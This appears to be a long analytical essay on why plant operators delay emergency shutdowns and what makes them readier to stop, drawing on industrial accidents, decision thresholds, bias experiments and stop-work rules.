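Jan Hayes, whose book includes the shift manager who twice shut down his whole plant, chose to study everyday decisions rather than disasters. She interviewed operational managers at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air traffic control organisation. When something had failed and the rules did not settle what to do, they often drew what she called a "line in the sand". They decided how far they would let the situation go, and stopped or cut back operations when it reached that point.

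Suppose a pump fails and the spare is running hot. At noon, a manager might decide to shut down if nobody has repaired the pump by four o'clock. At four, he only has to keep to that decision. Without a limit, he would have to decide again every few minutes, each time thinking that the repair is nearly finished. The managers handling the Richmond leak never set such a limit.

The interviews are good evidence that experienced managers can stop a plant without a rule requiring it, but poor evidence of how often they do. Managers are more likely to tell a researcher about limits they kept than about limits they ignored. A personal limit also helps only if it is set at the right level. Pilots who land from unstable approaches have personal limits too, but theirs are looser than the official ones.

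### How to tell reluctance from its rivals

At least four things other than reluctance can explain a late stop. An investigator can check for each in order before concluding that the operator was reluctant. The same checks will also work when someone is slow to stop an AI agent.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | Alarm logs, screen displays and radio calls show that the signal reached no one | FirstEnergy's controllers in Ohio, whose alarm software had failed |
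| They misdiagnosed it | They acted as if the signal meant something else | The night crew at DuPont's La Porte plant |
| Their authority was unclear | Written rules conflict, or people lost time asking whose approval they needed | The bridge of the Deepwater Horizon after the explosions |
| No control would have worked | Tests or damage show that an order to stop would have failed | The powered gates at Sayano-Shushenskaya |
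| Reluctance | They recognised a possible danger, had the authority and the means, and held off | The chemical plant operator who felt uncomfortable ordering an emergency shutdown |

Records made at the time are better evidence than later interviews, because everyone interviewed knows the outcome. People's actions are also often better evidence than their memories of what they were thinking.

A delayed shutdown can have more than one cause. If a crew misreads an alarm for an hour, then understands it and hesitates for ten minutes, only those ten minutes count as reluctance.

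### Misread alarms at La Porte

On 15 November 2014, almost 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan escaped at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, and killed four workers. Methyl mercaptan is a toxic, flammable liquid that turns to gas at about 6°C. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its final report on the accident in 2019.

The workers had been trying to restart a pesticide unit. Water had got into the methyl mercaptan line and formed an ice-like solid that blocked it. They ran hot water over the outside of the pipe to melt the blockage, with valves open to the waste gas vent system so that any pressure could escape. When the blockage cleared during the night, liquid methyl mercaptan flowed through the open valves into vent pipes meant for gas.

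The control room received alarms for high pressure in the vent pipes. Liquid often collected there, and the crew usually responded by draining the pipes. They did not connect the alarms with the line they had just unblocked. Two workers opened the drains, releasing methyl mercaptan inside the building. Both died, as did colleagues who went in to help them.

The crew fail the second test in the table. They noticed the alarms and acted on them, but what they did made sense only if the alarms meant what they usually meant. The workers at the drains weren't wearing breathing apparatus, and people who know that a pipe is full of toxic liquid don't open it next to themselves without protection. An investigator who began by looking for production pressure could still have interpreted the incident as reluctance, because the crew had been struggling to get the unit running and nobody stopped when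 the alarms sounded.

The remedy depends on why operators hesitate. The La Porte crew needed a way to know where the liquid was going, so a promise that nobody would blame them for a shutdown would have done little to help.

Other cases are less clear, since production pressure can also affect what people believe. An operator who badly wants to keep running may accept the first harmless explanation that fits. One test is whether he looked for evidence against it. An operator who sends someone to check a second gauge probably wants the truth. If he avoids checking because the answer might force a shutdown, he has already seen a possible danger, and his delay is much closer to reluctance than to an honest mistake.

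### How often is fear of blame the cause?

Fear of blame certainly makes some operators hesitate to shut a system down. The chemical plant operator who let a runaway reaction continue gave it as his reason. But it is much less certain that this fear is the usual cause of delay.

The BP and Chevron surveys measured what workers feared, but not how quickly they stopped anything. The aviation survey links pilots' attitudes to their decision to land or go around, and its results count against fear of punishment as the main cause of hesitation. Pilots who landed expected almost as much company support for a go-around as pilots who went around, and they reported more criticism for their decision. Peer pressure differed slightly between the groups, so embarrassment in front of a colleague may matter more than company discipline.

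Pride can also lead operators to keep a plant running. At BP's Whiting refinery, people told the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel about a "can do" culture in which workers took great pride in doing whatever was necessary to keep the refinery going. Managers acknowledged a culture of heroism and said they were trying to change it. An operator who enjoys rescuing a failing unit might delay shutting it down even if he were certain nobody would blame him for the shutdown.

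The water crews fit the blame explanation better. They stopped often, and operators told Havinga that colleagues had stopped work because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. But stopping also caused them little disruption, and somebody else could finish the job, so the study can't separate the effect of not being blamed from the effect of the low disruption.

A stronger test would compare sites where workers expect different amounts of blame, and measure how long operators take to trip a unit after a clear sign of danger. BP's five refineries would have suited this test when the panel surveyed them. If fear of blame causes delay, operators at Toledo and Texas City should have been slower than those at Cherry Point, after adjusting for differences in equipment and training. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

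## Why would a competent operator wait?

An operator who sees a possible danger can have sound reasons to wait before tripping the plant, even if nobody would blame him for the trip. He can also have poor reasons, which may feel much the same at the time. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures helps to tell them apart.

### When is a trip worth its cost?

Suppose a trip costs C in lost output and restarting, and an accident costs L, including a sum for deaths and injuries. The operator puts the probability that the danger is real at p. For simplicity, assume that a real danger always causes an accident if the plant keeps running, and that a trip always prevents it. Tripping then costs C whether or not the danger is real, while carrying on costs p × L on average. The operator should trip when:

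*p > C/L*

The trip threshold is C/L. If C is $2 million and L is $1 billion, the threshold is 0.2%. Even an operator who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should trip, because a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of tripping.

If operators made 500 trips exactly at the threshold, one would prevent an accident and the other 499 would look needless. Together, the 500 trips would cost $1 billion, the same as the accident. Operators would make many trips on stronger evidence, but even with p at 5%, 19 out of 20 trips would be false.

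Experience is therefore a poor guide. A plant with one such doubtful upset a month would take about 42 years to have 500 of them. An operator who made 50 trips at the threshold during a career would have about a 90% chance of never making one that was needed. Colleagues would probably call that operator nervous, although every trip was reasonable.

Nobody in a control room can tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.5%, so the formula is more useful for judging trips afterwards. If an accident would cost hundreds of times as much as a trip, a long run of false trips gives a manager little reason to conclude that the operators are too cautious.

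### What does the operator stand to lose?

The company pays C, but it may not pay all of L. If neighbours, workers and taxpayers would bear half the cost of an accident, a company that counted only its own losses would trip at 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

The operator pays neither sum. He risks blame, which could mean anything from teasing to dismissal. Call the blame for a false trip b and the blame for a missed trip m. If he trips, he expects blame of (1 − p) × b, because the trip is false with probability 1 − p. If he carries on, he expects p × m. An operator who cared only about blame would trip when:

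*p > b/(b + m)*

If m is ten times b, this threshold is about 9%, roughly 45 times 0.2%. Between the two, a trip is worth its cost, but the operator is personally safer if he waits. Above 9%, a trip is better for both him and everyone else.

On this model, operators shut the system down promptly when the danger is obvious and hesitate when the signs are faint. The Energy Institute also considers the dilemma hardest when the situation is unclear. A fire is obvious, but an unusual vibration may be normal, and a slightly "weeping" pipe joint may be the start of a larger leak.

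Harsher punishment for missed trips would not easily close the gap. Lowering the operator's threshold to 0.2% would require m to be 499 times b, and an employer who reprimands people for false trips has no penalty 499 times as bad. The offshore crew's joke that they would lose their jobs for pressing the "P45 button" illustrates the opposite extreme. If an operator would lose his job after either mistake, b equals m, and he protects himself best by waiting until the danger is 50% likely.

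Real operators care about more than blame. Most would be horrified to injure a colleague, and an operator standing beside a leaking pipe might die in the accident, so he has far more to lose from failing to shut down than a manager on shore. Fear of company punishment also explained little in the survey of pilots. The formula shows how far blame could move the decision, and most operators' thresholds probably lie between the two figures.

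### When is it better to check first?

An operator can also send someone to look before he decides. Suppose the check always settles the doubt. If there is no danger, the plant keeps running and the check costs almost nothing. If the fault is real, there is a probability h that it escalates into an accident during the check. Otherwise the operator learns the truth in time, trips the plant and pays C. On average, waiting costs:

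*p·h·L + p·(1 − h)·C*

Tripping at once costs C. The table uses the same values of C and L, with p at 1%.

| Chance that a real fault escalates during the check (h) | Average cost of checking first | Cost of tripping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.52 million | $2 million | Check |
| 20% | $2.02 million | $2 million | Almost equal |
| 50% | $5.01 million | $2 million | Trip |

A probability of 1% is five times the simple threshold, so an operator who ignored the option of checking would have shut the system down in all three cases. With h at 5%, checking first is better until p reaches almost 4%. Some delays that meet the strict definition of reluctance are therefore correct. The Energy Institute allows for this, and advises companies to explain when an operator may delay and consult others.

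Checking before shutting down makes sense only if the check is quick, safe and able to settle the doubt. Stripping the insulation at Richmond took much of the afternoon, and opening the drain at Toledo released the naphtha.

An operator can wait too long by ordering one check after another, because each check looks worthwhile if the operator believes it will be the last. Suppose a real fault has a 5% chance of escalating during each check. Over five inconclusive checks, the chance that it escalates is about 23%, which is past the break-even point in the table.

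The operator also has to guess h, which is small if the safety instrumented system works but may be much larger if somebody has bypassed it.

### How dangerous is stopping?

The calculation so far assumes that a trip makes the plant safe. In fact the shutdown or the restart might itself cause an accident. If the chance of one as costly as L is s, the operator should trip when:

*p > C/L + s*

If s, the chance that stopping causes a disaster, is one in 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. An operator would be justified in waiting until 9% only if stopping caused a disaster about one time in eleven.

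Rapid changes in temperature and pressure cause some of the danger. Metal expands as it heats and shrinks as it cools, so a sudden change strains welds, joints and linings. Bridges and Marshall's *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (2016) describes a review of an ammonia plant, which found that heating the plant too quickly during a restart could damage a vessel's steel lining and eventually make the vessel fail. Similar reviews across the industry have found that 3% to 6% of relief valves, which let out excess pressure, were too small for conditions that arise only outside normal running.

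Operators also have less practice at restarts than at normal running, and many of the usual safeguards are off or can't work fully during a restart. At Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, a lead operator and two very inexperienced helpers lit a heater after two weeks of maintenance. They had bypassed safety shutdown features and had not checked the firebox for gas. The heater exploded and killed a worker. Regulators found that the refinery had studied the unit's hazards only in normal operation.

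A plant can also explode while it is shut down. The CSB, the agency that investigated Richmond, describes one such explosion in a digest of startup and shutdown accidents. It happened in 2002 in a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi. Operators had shut the column down five weeks earlier and left 1,200 gallons of a chemical inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical until it broke down and exploded, injuring three workers.

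#### What the accident figures show

According to Bridges and Marshall, 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened outside routine operation, mainly during startup, shutdown or maintenance on running equipment. Since most continuous plants are shut down for no more than 5% of the year, they conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely at these times.

That estimate is probably too high, because maintenance on running equipment takes place while the plant is producing and so doesn't belong in the 5%. Accidents during such maintenance show the danger of keeping a plant running while people work on it. Phillips's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, exploded in 1989 and killed 23 workers after mistakes in clearing a blockage without shutting down the reactor. The Richmond group took a similar risk with the leaking pipe. Bridges also runs a consultancy that carries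 out the hazard reviews the paper recommends, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

The CSB cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents are five times more frequent during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study that found half of refining incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. According to the description of AIChE's training course *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures*, 45% of major accidents occur during startup alone.

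None of these figures separates restarts after emergency trips from restarts after planned work, which often changes the plant. In 2008, a pesticide unit at Bayer CropScience's site in Institute, West Virginia, exploded and killed two people while the company was restarting it with a new control system and a new vessel. Most trips don't involve changes on that scale. The figures are a good reason to take restarts seriously, but an operator can't get a value for s from them.

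Stopping is most dangerous where people depend on the system. Shutting down the Deepwater Horizon's engines would have disabled the rig's thrusters and fire pumps, and load shedding in Texas cut off heating during a freeze. In these cases, C includes lost lives as well as lost output. If stopping did $100 million of harm, the threshold would be 10%, and an operator would be right to wait at 5%.

### Why do false trips attract blame?

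The size of b depends on how managers and colleagues judge a trip, and people tend to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a set of medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the doctor an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

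This is outcome bias. Hindsight bias can't easily explain it, because the students knew that the risk was 8% whichever ending they read.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 standard deviations in one condition and 1.1 in the other, depending on whether the patient or the doctor made the choice. These are large effects by the usual standards of psychology. Even among people who said the outcome should not count, the difference was 0.64, though that estimate was very uncertain.

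Another of Baron and Hershey's findings applies more closely to an operator who has tripped a plant. In experiments with monetary gambles, students judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly, and less favorably when that option turned out well. After a false trip, an inspection shows that the option the operator rejected, keeping the plant running, would have been safe. His decision then looks worse than it did when he made it.

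Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A manager may not know what an operator saw before a false trip, but he could learn almost nothing about the operator's judgment from a single one. If an operator trips the system when there is a 0.2% chance that the danger is real, 99.8% of those trips will be false. For a much more nervous operator who trips at 0.02%, the figure is 99.98%.

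Experiments have therefore established that people who judge decisions show outcome bias. The idea that operators expect to be judged this way, and delay because of it, is an inference from cases such as the operator who let a runaway reaction continue. None of the experiments involved plant managers or measured how long anyone waited.

### Why do people press on?

Plan continuation is the tendency to stick to a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. The evidence from industry comes mostly from accidents. AIChE's *Persistence* (2014), a safety bulletin for plant workers, describes a 1995 explosion in Lodi, New Jersey, where workers were blending chemicals that react with water. The job went on for 24 times as long as expected, and the chemicals gave off heat and gas that nobody had planned for. The blender exploded as workers tried to empty it, killing five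 people. At BP's Texas City refinery and a fuel depot at Buncefield in England, both in 2005, operators kept filling vessels even though the instruments showed no rise in the level.

AIChE attributes these accidents partly to a failure to recognise that the process was not behaving as expected. On that reading, the crews were mistaken rather than reluctant to shut down. Like other collections of accidents, the bulletin can't show how often operators keep going, or how often they do so without an accident.

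Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, describes how the mistake can develop when people form one interpretation of a situation and then miss, or explain away, the information that should change it. Early signs can always be read as harmless. He cites research in which skilled weather forecasters began work by looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather and followed up small discrepancies, most of which turned out not to matter. Less skilled forecasters mainly reacted to other demands and kept no time for this. Even a competent operator is in much the same position as the less skilled forecasters when he is busy keeping a failing unit running.

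*Articulating the Differences Between Safety and Resilience* avoids the bias of accident files by studying 34 fishing skippers in a simulated campaign where safety conflicted with the catch. Once they had left harbour, the skippers never gave up fishing, even in extreme conditions, though they used several expert methods to reduce the risk.

This is stronger evidence that skilled people keep going, but it doesn't establish why. The skippers may have been attached to the plan or thought their precautions were enough. They also knew the storm was simulated, so continuing put them in no physical danger.

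### What happens when nobody else reacts?

Operators often have other people around them when they decide whether to shut a system down. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When each student sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who had been told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it.

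Many of those who said nothing had decided that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. The others' calm seems to have changed what they believed, lowering their estimate of p in the calculation, so most of them were not knowingly ignoring a fire. The Energy Institute calls this "copying", which means following others in ignoring a problem.

The experiment is good evidence that other people's inaction can delay a response to an ambiguous danger. But the students had no responsibility for the building. Plant operators have assigned duties and training, which should make them less dependent on other people's reactions. They may also trust their colleagues more than the students trusted two strangers, which would make them more likely to wait when their colleagues do nothing.

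Deference to a senior person can delay a stop even when somebody believes the danger is real. The Energy Institute calls this a "power gradient" and illustrates it with a passage from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a 1982 air crash in Japan, a co-pilot tried to pull the controls away from a malfunctioning captain. Perrow considers that unusual, because pilots and co-pilots tend to agree even when both are wrong. He writes that a deck officer at sea may stay "aghast and silent" while the captain runs the ship aground.

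Perrow's evidence for deference comes from accidents, and so does the Richmond worker's account to investigators of giving up an argument when everyone else seemed to agree. We can't tell from these cases whether people stayed silent out of deference or because the senior person had convinced them. A deck officer may also lack the authority to overrule the captain, in which case his silence isn't strictly reluctance.

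### How does the safety margin disappear?

An operator who has judged the odds sensibly can still be wrong because other people have weakened the plant's defences. Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial accidents, explained how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe.

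Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the unsafe one. People try small variations in how they work and keep those that save time or money, without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

Layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety because each change looks safe to the people who make it. If one crew disables an alarm, the automatic trip and the relief valve still work, so nothing happens. Another department may then postpone testing the valve, assuming the alarm and trip work.

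Rasmussen's example was the Zeebrugge disaster of 1987, in which a British ferry capsized off Belgium. Decisions about the ship's stability, loads, passenger numbers, harbours and timetable all contributed. Different people made these decisions at different times while trying to save money or time in their own part of the system, and none of them could see the whole risk.

Drift of this kind can turn a justified check into a serious mistake. Suppose an operator estimates h at 5% because he believes an automatic trip and a relief valve will protect the plant. If another shift has bypassed the trip and the valve is stuck, h may be 50%. Checking first would be right at 5%, but at 50% he runs ten times the risk he intended.

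Rasmussen based the theory on accident cases, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and on field studies of people at work. He didn't test it by experiment. He thought such pressures would "very likely" carry an organisation towards the boundary, but accident cases can't show how likely that is.

Woods explains why organisations struggle to correct themselves. Production is an acute goal, because people notice at once when they miss it. Safety is a chronic goal, which needs constant work and gives little visible return. When pressure rises, people tend to give up the safety work first. Giving up some production to reduce risk, which researchers in this field call a "sacrifice decision", goes against that tendency.

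Woods also describes how safety departments lose influence. They pour "cold water" on production by raising doubts, but often have "an empty gun" when line managers ask for practical help. Their warnings carry weight for a while after an accident, but managers sideline the departments again as the memory fades. He thinks this happened at NASA before both the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents.

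This account also comes from studying failures, so it is a plausible explanation of the shuttle accidents more than a measured effect.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The Energy Institute lists 14 factors that affect whether people will act. The table groups them by the part of the decision they influence.

| Part of the decision | Factors on the list | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the danger seems | Uncertainty; disbelief; copying others; complacency, such as assuming that an automatic system will deal with it | Experiment for copying; mostly cases for the rest |
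| What stopping would cost the operator | Past reprimands or ridicule; fear of more; mixed messages from managers; commercial pressure; managers' tolerance of risk; extra work | Surveys and cases; experiments show that judges have outcome bias, but not that it delays operators |
| Whether people challenge others | Power gradient; a company or national culture that discourages speaking up | Surveys and cases |
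| How prepared or cautious the person is | Lack of training; personality | Cases, including Salem for guidance and training |

The list is useful for investigating a delay, but it doesn't rank the factors, and several of them overlap. For example, a manager might say that shutdowns are acceptable but show by his manner that he would rather not have any. The operator then faces a mixed message, commercial pressure and fear of a reprimand at once, which an investigator could count as one cause or three.

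Asking people which factor affected them may not give a reliable answer either. Leung, Luu and Regehr (2012), in *First, do no harm*, interviewed surgeons at a teaching hospital about their decisions during operations. The surgeons openly acknowledged that production pressure influenced them, but were less willing to discuss differences in authority or the effect of money. If plant operators are similar, interviews will make deference and personal gain look less common than they are.

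## What makes operators readier to stop?

A company that wants faster shutdowns can automate the decision, set limits for it in advance, or reduce the personal risk to whoever orders one. These remedies address different causes of delay, so a remedy that helps an operator who is afraid to stop may not help an operator who misjudges the situation. Researchers have tested few of them in hazardous plants, and much of the evidence comes from cockpits, car factories and a railway station.

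### Automatic trips and the trouble with false ones

An automatic trip shuts the plant down at a set limit even if the operator fears blame, has misread the alarm or has left the room. Perez explains that engineers commonly design the trip so that a loss of power or signal also puts the plant in its safe state. A broken wire then causes a shutdown instead of leaving the plant unprotected.

The drawback is more spurious trips. Suppose a unit has two a year and faces a real danger once in ten years. Its operators will see 20 spurious trips for each necessary one, and at $2 million each, those 20 will cost $40 million. Somebody is likely to suggest a bypass eventually. The refinery operators who closed the steam valves on their furnace purge did so ostensibly to prevent false activations. Companies can't simply forbid bypasses, because technicians often need one to test or repair a sensor while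 the plant is running.

Engineers reduce spurious trips with voting logic, which shuts down the plant only when a set number of sensors agree. Suppose technicians check a vessel's pressure sensors once a month. In any month, each sensor has a 5% chance of sticking at a false high reading until the next check. If the pressure does rise, each has a 1% chance of missing it. The table assumes the sensors fail independently.

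| What trips the plant | Chance of a spurious trip in a month | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.73% | 0.03% |

With three sensors, exactly two can stick in three different ways, and all three can stick in one way, so the chance of a spurious trip is:

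*3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%*

The two-of-three arrangement cuts spurious trips by about 85% and missed dangers by 97% compared with a single sensor. Each two-sensor arrangement improves one figure and worsens the other.

Sensors don't always fail independently. A technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or the same sludge may block the pipes to them. If one failure in twenty affects all three at once, the chance of missing a real danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%.

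The evidence for automatic trips is good because engineers can test the sensors and valves and work out how often they fail, without guessing at anyone's motives. But a trip responds only to what its sensors measure, and fixed detectors offshore missed nearly half of the recorded gas leaks. Trips can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

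An automatic trip also does not make people readier to act on a danger that no sensor covers. It may make them less ready. According to the Energy Institute, one reason people fail to act is that they believe an automatic system will deal with the problem.

### Limits that settle the argument in advance

A fixed limit helps when operators can't tell whether a problem is bad enough to justify stopping, or keep ordering one more check. In the example of the vessel with the stuck valve, a written instruction to trip by hand at 13 bar would give the operator five minutes after the alarm to free the valve. If he failed, he could trip by hand without having to persuade anyone, five minutes before the automatic trip.

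Many workers have no such instruction. The United Steelworkers, a union that represents many American refinery workers, lists the lack of written shutdown criteria as one reason workers hesitate to shut down in its guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022). The guide quotes Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. She found that many companies require operators to intervene when something goes wrong, but do not specify when to do so or give them the information they need to decide. In her view, these policies serve to blame operators after an accident and do little for safety.

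The evidence on whether limits change behaviour is mixed. Texas grid controllers, who had limits agreed in advance, cut off customers quickly once the frequency collapsed. Airline pilots also have numerical limits, yet they abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. A couple of airlines do far better, so crews can learn to respect a limit, but a written limit is evidently not enough by itself. Perez notes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

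If a shutdown limit is set far below the real danger, operators learn that nothing happens when they exceed it, and if it is set too high, they stop too late. They may also come to treat any reading below the limit as permission to continue, even when they notice an odd vibration or a puddle under a pipe.

### Who may order a shutdown in California

Legal authority addresses a different problem, which is doubt about whose decision it is. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1980, American workers have had a clear right to refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Occupational Health & Safety's *Stop Work Authority* recounts the case behind the ruling. Whirlpool had told two workers to go out on a screen 20 feet above the factory floor, from which a colleague had fallen to his death nine days earlier. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for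 the rest of the day. The ruling protects workers who refuse such a task, but it doesn't entitle them to shut down the factory.

California went further in 2017, in response to the Richmond fire. Title 8, section 5189.1 of its regulations, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires refineries to have stop-work procedures that guarantee three things:

- Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
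- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit, because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

All employees of contractors also have the first two rights. This matters because companies sometimes give the authority to stop work to the wrong people. In 2007 a fire killed five contract painters in a tunnel at a hydroelectric plant in Colorado. The contract gave employees of the plant's owner, Xcel Energy, the authority to stop the work, but did not give it to the painters.

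The United Steelworkers' guide interprets the California rule as letting the operator in charge act without refinery management's permission. The clause doesn't state this explicitly, but the authority would add very little if it required a manager's consent.

The rule probably would not have changed the outcome at Richmond. A worker who wanted a shutdown would have had a clear right to recommend one, and the refinery would have had to record his recommendation. But the decision would still have rested with a head operator who had already judged a shutdown unnecessary. The rule might have helped more later that afternoon, if the head operator had changed his mind and the managers had not.

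Refineries must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown made under this authority, and the state can demand the records. Comparing recommendations with shutdowns would show how often operators in charge act on a warning, but it would miss the times a worker kept quiet. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so there is no good evidence on whether the rule has made shutdowns quicker.

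The oil industry has contested the rule since 2019, mostly over parts other than the stop-work clauses. In a 2024 settlement, the state agreed to propose changes to the definitions, the hazard analyses and how employees take part in safety work. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) keeps the stop-work clauses. A union-backed bill would have put them into statute, where regulators could not change them. According to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the bill passed the state Senate 30 to 9 but stalled in the Assembly on 31 August 2026. The industry objected mainly to letting unions choose the workers' representatives. Neither side offered figures on how often anyone had used the stop-work clauses.

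Federal policy is moving the other way. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed changes to its chemical accident rules that would remove the stop-work provisions it had adopted in 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*.

#### What unions have negotiated

Union contracts can settle questions that the California clauses leave open, such as what happens when a worker and a manager disagree. Under a 2021 agreement at a refinery in Delaware City, an unresolved concern goes from the supervisor to the department manager and the local union president, who report to the refinery manager. Nobody loses pay for stopping, even if there turns out to have been no danger. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work can't resume until the people affected agree. At the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, an arbitrator decides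 whether a job was unsafe. The worker stays off the job until then, but the clause doesn't itself require the job to stop.

The union's model contract would let any employee stop an operation or process. But under its more cautious step-by-step procedure, a worker worried about a whole operation should recommend a stop to a supervisor. The union seems to face the same difficulty as California, since few people would want every worker on site to be able to shut down a refinery unit alone.

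The guide acknowledges that there are few American studies of stop-work programmes. It argues that employers are much less likely to retaliate when workers act together through their union. This is plausible, but the guide gives no data for it. It also summarises four fatal accidents at sites with a written policy or rule on stopping work. These accidents show only that a written policy or rule isn't enough by itself.

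### Less blame for stopping

If operators wait because they expect blame, a company can promise not to blame them for false trips. The model of an operator who cares only about blame suggests that the promise has to remove almost all of it. That operator waited until the danger was about 9% likely instead of 0.2%. Halving the blame for false trips lowers his threshold only to about 5%, and the company would have to remove 98% of the blame to lower it to 0.2%.

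Real operators care about more than blame, but the model helps explain why a little teasing could undo a generous policy. The Energy Institute advises companies to treat any penalty for shutting down, "however minor", as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Many airlines have a no-blame go-around policy, which means they won't discipline a crew for breaking off a landing. Few of the pilots in the survey reported company reprimands for going around, yet crews still land from nearly all unstable approaches, so removing the threat of punishment isn't enough. It might help more where operators fear punishment, as at BP's Toledo refinery.

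Managers also have to be careful about how they investigate a false trip. At the chemical plant with the runaway reaction, second-guessing by investigators was enough to discourage an operator from shutting down, even without discipline. The Center for Chemical Process Safety advises leaders to compliment people who stop work, find out why they stopped and fix the cause, without second-guessing them. A company can follow that advice and still learn from a false trip if it focuses more on the faulty gauge than on the operator who trusted it.

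#### Should stopping be a duty?

American offshore rules give workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop dangerous work. In the model, this duty should make people readier to stop, because it increases the blame for failing to stop when they should have. But after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that such a duty might lead workers to try to ignore certain activities, so that nobody could later fault them for failing to intervene. Someone who avoids looking can escape blame both for stopping unnecessarily and for failing to stop. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the operator has already noticed the danger.

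Britain and Norway take the other approach for workers' safety representatives. British offshore regulations impose no duty on them to act, and under Norwegian law a representative who halts work isn't liable for the company's losses. The Board considers this kind of protection crucial. Its argument makes sense, but the Board reasons from how people might respond to the rules and doesn't compare how quickly they stop work in the three countries.

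#### The vice president's praise

Managers can go beyond not blaming operators for stopping and praise them for it. The Energy Institute describes two operators at an offshore facility who were inspecting pipework before starting a high-pressure compressor. They noticed a leaking valve and condensation around a plug on a pressure gauge. They stopped the planned work and isolated the system for a repair, which delayed the start-up by 12 hours. The vice president in charge of the business praised the crew and visibly supported what they had done.

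This is a good example for other managers to follow, but it is weak evidence that praise works, because the praise came after the decision and the case doesn't show what anyone at the facility did the next time. The operators had also found a real leak, and they were postponing a start-up, which is easier than tripping a plant in full production. A vice president who praised a crew for a costly false trip would send a much stronger message.

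### Toyota's cord and other cheap stops

People have less reason to put off stopping when it is less disruptive. Toyota's andon cord is the best-known example. A worker on the assembly line who sees a defect, or can't finish a job in time, pulls a cord that runs alongside the line. A board lights up to show where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help.

After the first pull, the car keeps moving towards a fixed point at the end of the work station, which often gives the team leader less than a minute to solve the problem. If they solve it in time, a second pull cancels the call and no production is lost. Otherwise, that section of the line stops when the car reaches the fixed point.

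In 1984 Toyota and General Motors opened a joint factory in Fremont, California, called NUMMI. Toyota ran it and hired most of the workers from a plant GM had closed there two years earlier. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, wrote in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2010 that GM's managers had asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the production line. Toyota replied that stopping it would be their obligation. The workers did use the cord that stopped the line, and the factory was soon making some of GM's best-built cars.

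NUMMI is fairly good evidence that people who seldom stopped a line under one system will stop it more readily under another. It can't isolate the effect of the cord, because Toyota also changed training, management and job security. NUMMI may also explain why an obligation to stop can work in a car factory, even though the Chemical Safety Board distrusts such an obligation offshore. Pulling the cord brings help within seconds and usually doesn't reduce output, so a worker has little reason to ignore a problem.

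A car factory is also easier to stop because a half-built car can safely sit still, while a reactor full of hot liquid may not be safe to leave. In a process plant, cutting the feed or putting the unit on standby is cheaper than a full shutdown, and these measures work if they reduce the danger. A partial stop that leaves the danger in place, like the cut in feed at Richmond, can make people feel they have dealt with a problem when they have only delayed it.

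After a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the line stops at the end of a set time unless somebody has solved the problem, whereas the unit at Richmond kept running unless somebody decided to shut it down. A refinery could copy Toyota's default by starting a clock when an operator reports a leak that nobody can isolate, and beginning a controlled shutdown after, say, 20 minutes unless the crew had found the cause and judged it safe. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a rule.

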